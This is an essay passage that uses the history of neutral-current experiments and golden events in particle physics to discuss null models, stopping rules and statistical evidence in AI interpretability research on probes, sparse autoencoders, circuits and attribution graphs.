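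The paper reported a 5.2 standard deviation effect, although dividing 0.29 by its uncertainty of 0.09 gives only 3.2. The larger number measured how far the data lay from what physicists would expect if there were no neutral currents. Suppose an experimenter expects 100 background events and counts 150. Counts usually vary by about their square root, so the excess of 50 is 5 times the expected variation in the background (√100 = 10), but only about 4 times the uncertainty in her own count (√150 ≈ 12). Both referees wanted the more cautious calculation and advised against publication until the group had answered their objections.

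Meanwhile, David Cline and Alfred Mann, two of the group's leaders, rebuilt the detector to catch more wide-angle muons. They placed a muon detector closer to the target, behind 13 inches of steel instead of 4 feet of iron. Energetic hadrons could now pass through the steel and look like muons, so the group counted some neutral-current events as charged-current events.

The group knew that hadrons might punch through but underestimated how many did. An October estimate put the share of hadron showers that punched through at 13 per cent, and the true share turned out to be more than twice that. In November the group found 18 events without a muon for every 100 with one, and thought it was detecting about 85 per cent of muons. On a rough calculation using the 13 per cent figure, 18 / 0.87 ≈ 20.7 of the 118 events really had no detected muon, which leaves 97.3 with one. Correcting for missed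 muons gives 97.3 / 0.85 ≈ 114.5 charged-current events and only 3.5 neutral-current events, a ratio of 0.03. With 30 per cent punching through, the ratio would be about 0.09.

The obvious checks were hard to interpret. Sulak saw that events without muons became rarer towards the back of the target. This could mean that hadrons starting near the steel were punching through it, or that wide-angle muons starting further forward were escaping. Mann and a colleague tried to avoid losing muons by concentrating on events near the back. But hadrons were most likely to punch through in these events, and the resulting ratio, 0.057 ± 0.053, was consistent with zero.

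The group drafted a paper reporting no neutral currents, and Cline, Mann and Rubbia signed a letter telling Lagarrigue. Fermilab's director advised them to wait, so they didn't send it, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy to CERN. CERN's director general called in the Gargamelle physicists and questioned them. Many European physicists assumed that Gargamelle's result was wrong, and, according to CERN Courier, one senior physicist at CERN lost half his wine cellar betting against it.

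Cline had spent much of his career setting limits on neutral currents in kaon decays, and at first he believed the new result. In a memorandum he circulated on 13 December, he argued that three pieces of evidence pointed to a real signal of about 10 per cent. The simulation gave a ratio of 0.1, the events were spread through the detector as neutrino events should be, and 5 of 20 candidates showed no sign of a wide-angle track. He wrote, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

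Five days later, three colleagues finished a thorough study of the hadrons that punched through, which raised the ratio to between 0.12 and 0.15. The group published its original result and then a second paper confirming it, but by then other physicists were joking that the group had discovered "alternating neutral currents".

### Einstein and de Haas

Cline and Mann nearly stopped their experiment when they got the result they expected. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas did stop at that point in 1915, while trying to show that magnetism comes from electrons circling inside atoms. They hung an iron cylinder in a coil and measured how it twisted when they reversed its magnetisation. From the twist they could calculate the gyromagnetic ratio, which compares the electrons' magnetism with their angular momentum.

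Einstein and de Haas's theory predicted the ratio they measured, that of magnetic moment to angular momentum. An electron with charge e and mass m, moving at speed v around a circle of radius r, has a magnetic moment of evr/2 and an angular momentum of mvr. The ratio is therefore e/2m, whatever the speed or radius. Physicists write the measured ratio as g times e/2m, so circling electrons should give g = 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors when their measurements agreed with this value.

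Suppose an experimenter's first reading is 0.6, and correcting successive errors changes it to 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and then 2.0. If she expects 1, she will stop after two corrections and believe that her apparatus works. Each correction is legitimate, but her expectation determines when she stops. The CERN group's wrong limit of 3 per cent may have survived for a similar reason, since nobody had much cause to question a low number.

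Because the value of g mattered, other experimenters repeated the measurement many times. They eventually agreed on a value close to 2, rather than the 1 that Einstein and de Haas's theory predicted. The value is close to 2 because iron's magnetism comes mainly from its electrons' spin, not their orbits. Repetition would not have corrected the error if everyone had expected 1 and stopped when they found it. It helps when later experimenters have different expectations or keep looking for errors after their result agrees with theory.

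### Profitable work or good reasons

Pickering, the critic of Morpurgo's quark search, explains the end of the neutral-current episode differently. His central claim in *Against Putting the Phenomena First* (1984), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that physicists accepted neutral currents because they could see how to "ply their trade more profitably" if the currents were real. He also argues that scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments and to adjust their techniques until they find what fits.

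Pickering's account helps explain what physicists chose to look for and when. They paid little attention to neutral currents until 't Hooft's proof made the theory attractive, and the Fermilab group changed its trigger only after Weinberg explained why it should. *Weak Neutral Current Unveiled*, by a member of the Gargamelle group, attributes an earlier failure to believe the evidence partly to "mental blocking, by theoretical prejudice". Once physicists accepted neutral currents, they had years of new measurements to make.

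Pickering's account doesn't explain as well why Cline and Mann changed their minds. Their earlier work had given them reasons to doubt neutral currents, and they had a draft paper arguing against them. They gave it up after studying the steel plate and finding events they could not explain away. Both groups' early results also matched the Weinberg-Salam theory poorly, which makes it less likely that they had adjusted their experiments to fit it. The theory has one adjustable number, now known to be about 0.23. Gargamelle's first results suggested 0.3 to 0.4, and according to CERN Courier, the Fermilab ratios did not fit the theory for any value. Pickering could answer that physicists accepted neutral currents despite this poor fit because the theory was so useful. That might explain their enthusiasm for the theory, but not why the events remained after both groups had tried to remove them.

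Franklin objects that Pickering's two motives can conflict, since overthrowing an accepted theory may create more work than keeping it. He thinks physicists had good reasons to believe in neutral currents. The Gargamelle group had eliminated the likely alternatives and tested its calculation with protons. The main background was neutrons at CERN and escaping muons at Fermilab, so one mistake was unlikely to have misled both groups. By June 1974, other experiments had also found neutral currents.

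Galison's account is strongest on how a divided group comes to agree. Its members work on different backgrounds and find different evidence convincing, and the result gains support as each attempt to explain it away fails. But the account describes when experimenters stop, not whether they are right to. In November 1973, three leaders of the Fermilab group were ready to announce, mistakenly, that they had found no neutral currents. They still had to explain a conflicting result from CERN, and their director told them to wait. The extra weeks gave their colleagues time to find the error.

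## Null models and stopping rules in interpretability

The Gargamelle physicists could not switch off the neutrons without also switching off the neutrinos. But interpretability researchers can build a network that has learned nothing, apply the same tool to it, and see how much of their result remains. This kind of comparison case, which lacks the effect they are looking for, is called a null model.

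What counts as background depends on the claim. Suppose a probe can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. If the researcher claims only that the activations contain information about the verdict, success on new reviews is enough. If she claims that the network learned to work out the verdict, she has to rule out three other sources of the probe's success.

| Source of the reading | Example | Control |
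|---|---|---|
| The text | Words such as "dreadful" give the verdict away | Replace the text with noise, or apply the tool to the word vectors before any layer has processed them |
| The architecture | Even untrained layers pass on which words the text contains | Keep the architecture and randomise the weights |
| The tool | A flexible probe memorises its labels, or a huge dictionary contains a suitable latent by luck | Give the probe random labels, or the SAE a random dictionary |

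### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, such as "adverb" for "dog", and kept it the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

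| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo.

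Tests with random labels and tests with random weights can lead to different conclusions. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. These scores suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that individual words are harder to recognise in the trained layer, so the probe must have relied on something else there.

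Critics doubt that control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the tasks are too unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

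Random labels also cannot expose a confound. The earlier probe, which detects short texts instead of French ones, would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to show that the activations encode the intended property.

Researchers can design a control for a confound they already suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate successful from failed states in a model's reasoning. Success rates varied with a state's position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. For the control, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers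 still beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as the full explanation, but not other confounds.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights control to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. An embedding here is the vector with which a token enters the network.

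| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | They redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors at the input and output |
| Step 0 | They used the model as it was before training began |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred |

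The noise control destroys the structure of the text, because the word "dog" enters the network as different numbers each time. The other altered versions keep the text and remove some or all of what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on each version, mostly with 100 million tokens, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, wrote a description of each latent. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC.

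In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of both versions about equally well. In small models such as Pythia 70M, the randomised versions scored lower, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer network. The scores therefore became less informative as the networks grew.

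One difference did appear. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activity. A latent that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers handle more abstract properties. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so many latents were simply detectors of one or a few tokens.

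However, entropy is informative about abstraction only for latents that also have accurate descriptions. It was consistently high in the noise control, where the latents had no meaning.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They recommend that researchers routinely include randomised networks for comparison.

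A defender of SAEs can reply that the readings of the random networks were correct. Suppose "Paris" enters a network as (1, 0), and a layer with random weights turns this into (−0.3, 1.2). Leaving aside what the layer mixes in from other words, it does the same every time, so an SAE can give "Paris" its own latent, and the label will be accurate. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives the same sum of new directions:

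x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, so Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … .

Their small experiments suggested that random layers make this sparse structure even easier to find, but did not settle whether preserving or amplifying it matters more in language models. Either way, the latent for "Paris" is not an artifact of the SAE. Inferring from its accurate label that the network had learned something would still be a mistake, like attributing an event in a bubble chamber to a neutrino when a real neutron caused it.

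### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and limit the SAE's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the directions used to rebuild the activation. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more.

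The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. In one comparison they accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 85 per cent for the trained SAE. Their latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But the soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it sounds. Each direction has 2,304 entries, and two random directions of that length typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still move to

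v = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is its random start and u is any direction at right angles to r. Its cosine with u is then 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Training can therefore aim every latent quite well at something in the data, and the encoder is free to learn as usual.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and on some measures they did clearly worse than trained SAEs. The SAE explained 58 per cent of the variation with a frozen decoder and 60 per cent with a frozen encoder. Another test edits one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks that others, such as its language, stay the same. Trained SAEs scored about 0.73 on this test, and SAEs with frozen decoders scored about 0.6. The test trains a mask to choose which latents to change, so some of the success with random directions may come from the mask.

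In a third test, the researchers picked the single latent that best separated texts with some property from texts without it. Accuracy was the same with or without a frozen decoder, at 0.70 in one comparison. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any property by chance, just as some of a physicist's thousand bins will contain a bump.

A null model can also test the metric itself. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One metric, CKNNA, was correctly lower for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A researcher who had checked CKNNA only against random activations would have trusted the metric.

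### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to track the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit null models.

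The basic test is simple. The researcher applies her whole method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

A small p means that randomised networks rarely do so well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Suppose a probe for the verdict of film reviews is right 80 per cent of the time on a trained network. On randomised copies it averages 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Compared with guessing, the trained network is ahead by 30 points, but the randomised copies account for 26 of them. The excess is

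(0.80 − 0.76) / 0.03 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations.

If the copies' scores follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of them reach 0.80. With 9 out of 100 copies at or above that score, p is 10/101, or about 0.1. If she tried twelve layers and reported the best, and the layers varied independently, an excess this large would turn up by chance about two times in three.

Because she has a single trained network, she needs to know how far a single random network's score can stray from the average. Dividing the excess by the uncertainty in the average, which for 100 copies is only 0.03/√100 = 0.003, would wrongly make it look like 13 standard deviations. Testing more random copies will not narrow the spread of individual scores, but training more networks would help. If ten trained networks averaged 0.80 with the same spread, the difference between the averages would be about 4 standard deviations, which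 is good evidence that training raises the score a little.

*The Dead Salmons* reports tests of this kind, each with 100 randomised networks. Probes for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random processing.

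In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using only the word vectors of Pythia 160M, they accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. They accounted for about 38 per cent after the vectors had passed through randomised layers, and slightly more after trained layers. By the final layers the difference between trained and randomised was about 25 standard deviations, so it was almost certainly real, but most of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

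A faulty null model can also hide a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions for moral content with random directions that had the same spread as the network's activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single entry of the activation accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, so nearly all the random directions pointed roughly the same way. One in twenty had more than 92 per cent of its length inside the "moral" subspace, so a genuine moral direction could hardly stand out. His main remedy is to rescale each entry by its standard deviation.

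### Underspecified and overdetermined explanations

An explanation can fit a trained network better than it fits any random network and still be one of several that fit. *The Dead Salmons* gives two reasons for this. One is underspecification, which means that the data support rival explanations equally well, as with the two earlier probes for French, which were equally accurate but read different entries of the activation. Underspecification mainly affects probes and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by allowing only certain explanations, such as simple ones.

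Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods. A behaviour is overdetermined when the network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce it, as in the earlier network, where either of two copies of the input can turn the output on. Preferring simple circuits does not help choose between the two one-unit circuits in that network, since they are equally simple.

Researchers can distinguish the candidate circuits by intervening on the network's units. If the input is 0 and the first unit is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only the second unit would output 0. Forcing the second unit instead rules out the circuit containing only the first, so only the circuit with both units remains. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

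### Tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already built statistical tests for circuits, three of which set a strict standard. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the whole network are about equally likely to outperform each other on an example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still related to the whole network's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. It adds a random path, presumed useless, to the circuit and checks whether removing one of the circuit's own connections matters more than removing one from the added path.

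Two circuits that the researchers had compiled into networks passed all three tests, which is a useful check on the tests. None of the circuits that people had discovered in trained networks passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given one.

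The indirect-object and later-year circuits still matched the whole network's behaviour more closely than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the network. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and half of those from the later-year circuit with little loss.

In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show that it is bad, so a bad circuit is more likely to pass when there are few examples. Suppose the equivalence test allows a circuit to win on 40 to 60 per cent of examples. A circuit that wins 3 times out of 10 passes, because that could easily be chance, while one that wins 300 times out of 1,000 fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

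The result can also depend on how the researcher removes components. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the entire network did less damage than removing only the indirect-object circuit. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2025 analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard in which the circuits that a discovery method found varied with minor experimental choices. The paper also treats Shi and colleagues' tests as one case of a wider scheme that covers probes and causal abstraction.

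### When researchers stop

Interpretability researchers have often stopped investigating once they got a good score. According to Korznikov and colleagues, researchers had taken strong results on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing as evidence that SAEs find a model's true features. Stopping there resembles what Einstein and de Haas did, because a researcher who gets the high score she hoped for has little reason to look for backgrounds.

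Studies that use null models usually stop after a planned set of comparisons. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each network and left the cause of the similarity to future work. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and mostly tested whether a candidate beat at least 90 per cent of them, at a significance level of 0.05. They let users choose a different percentage and different random circuits, whereas particle physicists share a threshold of five standard deviations.

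Interpretability does not appear to have an equivalent rule for when a claim has been tested enough. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report their null models, their uncertainty and the alternatives they have not excluded. It says this need not take much computation, since some controls take a single run of the network. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Lee and colleagues call for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These are proposals for the field to adopt, and they concern the quality of a claim more than how much testing it needs.

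A researcher can at least set her own stopping point before she sees the result. Reblitz-Richardson advises working out in advance whether an experiment could detect the effect. In the film-review example, the probe would have to score about 0.81 to beat 95 per cent of the randomised copies (0.76 + 1.645 × 0.03). If she expects it to score 0.80, she should change the experiment before running it, for instance by choosing reviews whose individual words do not reveal the verdict.

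## Single pictures and accumulated counts as evidence

A probe's accuracy on a thousand film reviews is a different kind of evidence from a detailed account of how a network answers one question. Physicists long disagreed about a similar difference. Some members of the Gargamelle group relied on a single photograph, and others on counts and calculations. Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) traces such differences to two traditions of building particle detectors.

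### Pictures and clicks

The image tradition began with the cloud chamber, which Charles Wilson developed while studying rain. A charged particle passing through damp air leaves a trail of charged atoms, water droplets form around them, and a camera photographs the trail. Later physicists recorded tracks in photographic emulsions and bubble chambers. These instruments show a great deal about a single event, such as how many particles came out and how their paths curved.

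The logic tradition began with the Geiger-Müller counter, which gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through it. One pulse means very little, so physicists wired counters together to register only certain combinations, such as three in a row firing at once, and recorded many such events. Spark chambers and wire chambers belong to the same tradition. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, says the two traditions differ in training, technique and what counts as a demonstration.

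Physicists in the image tradition hoped for a golden event, which Galison defined as a "single picture of such clarity and distinctness that it commands acceptance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Those in the logic tradition wanted an excess of events over the background that was too large to be due to chance.

Each side had reasons to distrust the other. According to Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters*, cloud chambers were slow, missed most particles, and needed many trained women to search thousands of photographs. The physicist Panofsky (1997) points out in *Where Engine Grease Meets Up With Experimental Results* that physicists could not wait for an interesting event and then expand a bubble chamber to record it, so rare events were hard to find among common ones. A striking picture might also be a fluke.

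Electronic detectors, however, could miss whatever their designers had not thought to look for, as Fermilab's original trigger would have missed neutral currents. Luis Alvarez, who built giant bubble chambers at Berkeley, wanted people to keep looking at the photographs because he believed that machines would remain worse than people at recognising the unexpected (Galison 1999, *Author's Response*). He hoped to find an unknown kind of particle, which he called the "zoo-on".

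The two traditions merged in the last quarter of the century. One of Galison's main examples is the Time Projection Chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. A particle crossing such a chamber frees electrons from a gas, and an electric field pulls them at a steady speed towards a plate covered with sensors. Where an electron lands gives two coordinates of its starting point, and its arrival time gives the third. If electrons drift 5 centimetres per microsecond, one that arrives after 10 microseconds started 50 centimetres from the plate. A computer turns thousands of sensor pulses into a three-dimensional picture of the tracks, and can do this for a great many events. American Scientist's *Image and Logic* (1998) describes such detectors as making images through logic, because each measurement is meaningless by itself.

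### The Aachen electron

Gargamelle's golden event was found in Aachen in early January 1973, during a routine second look at some film. A scanner, H. von Hoengen, noticed an odd track but misclassified it, and a research student, Franz Hasert, then recognised it as an electron. The track seemed to start in the middle of the liquid with no other track leading to it, as it would if an unseen neutrino had struck the electron. Because the picture showed no muon, the lone electron suggested a neutral current.

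Helmut Faissner, who led the Aachen physicists, called the photograph a picture-book example of what they had awaited for months. Galison recounts that the electron had high energy and moved in the beam's direction, with no other event nearby. It was also far enough inside the chamber that a photon was unlikely to have produced it.

One important background remained, because the beam contained a few electron neutrinos. One of these could hit a neutron and produce an electron and a proton, and if the proton had too little energy to leave a visible track, the photograph would look the same. Faissner flew to England to show the picture to Donald Perkins, who had studied the backgrounds. Lagarrigue had once said that a single distinct electron would be enough to settle a different question about neutrinos, but he now told the Aachen group to keep working on the background. Their paper, *Search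 for Elastic Muon-Neutrino Electron Scattering* (Hasert, Faissner and colleagues, 1973), did not reach the journal until 2 July.

The single photograph convinced the group that the search was worthwhile, and they changed their plans well before they were ready to publish the picture as evidence. Before January, only a few members had worked mainly on neutral currents. On 19 February, André Rousset cited the electron when he asked CERN for two more experiments of a million pictures each.

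### Staley's objection

The philosopher Kent Staley argued in 1999 that Galison had exaggerated the difference between the traditions. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that physicists in both used the same statistical form of argument, "even when basing discovery claims on single, golden events". On this view, a golden event is convincing because physicists expect almost no background events that look like it.

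If background events occur independently and physicists expect b of them on average, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−b).

With b = 0.01, P is about 1 per cent. With b = 1, P is 63 per cent, and the same photograph would be very weak evidence.

The detail in a picture makes b small. Suppose the film contains ten stray electrons from known backgrounds. If one in ten has enough energy, one in ten of those is directed along the beam, and one in ten of those has no other event nearby, the expected number that pass all three tests is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A counter that registered only the passage of an electron would count all ten. Both physicists need more events than background would be likely to produce, which can be just one for the image physicist but is many for the counter physicist.

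The calculation also depends on how many kinds of picture the group would have treated as a discovery. If there were 50 kinds, each with an expected background of 0.01, the total expected background would be 0.5, and the chance of background producing at least one such picture would be 39 per cent. The Gargamelle physicists were better protected against this error because they had decided to look for lone electrons before they found one.

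The size of the expected signal also matters. Suppose the expected background is 0.01 events. If a theory predicts one real event on average, seeing exactly one event is about 37 times as probable under the theory as from background alone. If the theory predicts nine, seeing exactly one is about nine times less probable than from background alone, so the same photograph would count against that prediction.

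Even a convincing golden event gives a poor estimate of how often such events happen. If the true average were below about 0.1 events, physicists would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing any. If it were above 3.9, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Any average between those values remains plausible, and the highest is 37 times the lowest. Five years after the Aachen discovery, Blietschau, Coremans and colleagues (1978) had one candidate from Gargamelle's exposures to a CERN neutrino beam and used it only to set an upper limit on the rate.

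A later Gargamelle experiment, which used a beam from a more powerful accelerator, produced much stronger evidence. Carnesecchi's *Muon Neutrino* reports ten isolated electrons with an expected background of 0.2 ± 0.2. Background alone would almost never produce ten, and the group now had enough events to compare the strength of the interaction with the theory's predictions.

Galison had already accepted in his book that image physicists could use statistics, but considered this "by no means necessary for most applications". He wrote that arguments in the logic tradition were "inherently and inalienably statistical". He meant that a counter physicist has demonstrated nothing until she calculates an excess over background, whereas an image physicist can often see that the alternatives do not fit.

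But seeing that the alternatives do not fit means judging that b is small, even if nobody writes down a number. In his own history, Galison describes how Cline and his colleagues found three bubble-chamber pictures in 1964, years before the Fermilab experiment, that might have shown a rare kaon decay. They argued that two came from background and found the third too ambiguous to claim as a discovery. Cline liked to talk about "gold-plated" events, and even the electronic detector at Fermilab produced photographs from its spark chambers. Staley seems right about what justifies belief in a golden event, but Galison's distinction still helps explain what different physicists noticed first and how they decided what to build.

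### Attribution graphs as pictures

Galison wrote about particle detectors and did not propose extending his distinction to interpretability, so the comparison here is an interpretation. In interpretability, the closest counterpart to a golden event is a detailed case study, such as Anthropic's demonstration with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, contains many more.

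Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, each of which describes how the model handles a single prompt. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". To make the graphs, they first trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a few latents to imitate part of the network's computation, in this case the blocks that process each token separately. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to all later layers.

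Next, they run the model on the prompt and build a substitute network in which the transcoder replaces those blocks. They fix the attention patterns and the factors by which the network rescales its activations at their values from the real run. They also add error terms to correct for what the transcoder misses, so that the substitute exactly matches the model's output on this prompt.

With these quantities fixed, the input to each latent is a sum. If an earlier latent has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5, it contributes 3. Another with an activity of 1 and a connection of strength −0.5 contributes −0.5, so together they contribute 2.5. The graph shows each contribution as an edge. The researchers then remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the answer, and group latents with similar meanings by hand.

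In the Dallas graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct path also leads from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents, Claude answered "Sacramento".

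"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs explain only part of what the model does.

Applied to graphs, Staley's question is how often a convincing one would turn up if its explanation were wrong. Suppose researchers make graphs for 100 prompts. If 21 are right and 5 per cent of the other 79 look convincing anyway, they will have about 25 convincing graphs, of which 4 are wrong. If only 11 are right and 16 per cent of the other 89 look convincing, they will again have about 25, but more than half will be wrong. The success rate of a quarter is compatible with both cases, so it doesn't show how many of the convincing graphs are wrong.

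Interventions reduce this background, because few wrong explanations would predict "Sacramento". But the California latents might promote the word "Sacramento" directly, without any step that looks up a capital. Researchers could check by making the same replacement in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the latents represent the state, the answer should become "Los Angeles".

### Benchmarks as counters

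A benchmark applies the same measurement to many cases and reports the total. *SAEBench* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, scores more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Some are standard, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations with a given number of latents. Others test whether an SAE separates different concepts, or whether researchers can use it to remove knowledge from a model. SAEs that improved on the standard measures did not reliably improve on the others, which nobody could have learned from a few well-chosen latents. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, which contain smaller dictionaries that must also work by themselves, did slightly worse on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts.

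The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, covers four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating a variable that the network uses in a task. Distributed alignment search did best on the second part, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. Because distributed alignment search trains its directions to produce the desired effect, its high score is open to the objections that Makelov and colleagues raised.

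In the comparison of probes discussed earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets. They also made the task harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with so many, even a method with no real advantage will win on some by chance. A researcher could present those wins as golden events.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of ordinary probes with one that also included sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes. They picked a method from each toolkit without using the final test data, and adding SAE probes did not consistently improve the results. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, likewise found that simple mean-difference directions were better than SAEs at detecting concepts, and that prompting was better at steering.

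Results from 2026 make some of the scores look less informative. SAEBench includes a test of how well a few latents can identify a property of a text, and in a similar test, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders did as well as trained ones. Such scores may not measure what a decoder learned in training, just as a counter that clicks equally often with and without a source doesn't measure the source.

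Totals and averages can also hide errors in individual cases. Suppose a whole network scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one on each of two prompts, while a circuit's margin is 7 points on one prompt and 1 on the other. The circuit's average margin is 4, the same as the network's, although it differs from the network by 3 points on each prompt.

### Running the event again

Physicists trained in one tradition or the other, but interpretability researchers often do both kinds of work. Samuel Marks, for example, led the study in which teams searched one Claude model for a hidden objective and also worked on SAEBench.

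A more important difference is that the Gargamelle physicists could not send the same neutrino through the chamber again, whereas an interpretability researcher can rerun a prompt. An exact repetition adds little, because a network with the same weights and input computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. She learns more by changing the prompt. She could write 200 questions about capitals, using different cities, and test the replacement of one state with another on all of them. If it works on 180, the success rate is 90 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. She should choose the questions before she sees any graphs, so that she cannot keep only the cities that suit her explanation.

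She can also examine the individual failures behind the total. In a counter experiment, whatever the detector failed to record about an event is lost, but here all 20 failures are still available, and she can make an attribution graph for each. If the direct path from city to capital is stronger in those graphs than in the graphs for successful replacements, she has a hypothesis about why the replacement failed. She can test it by blocking that path in a new set of prompts and counting again.

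## Whether dictionary features belong to the network or to the method

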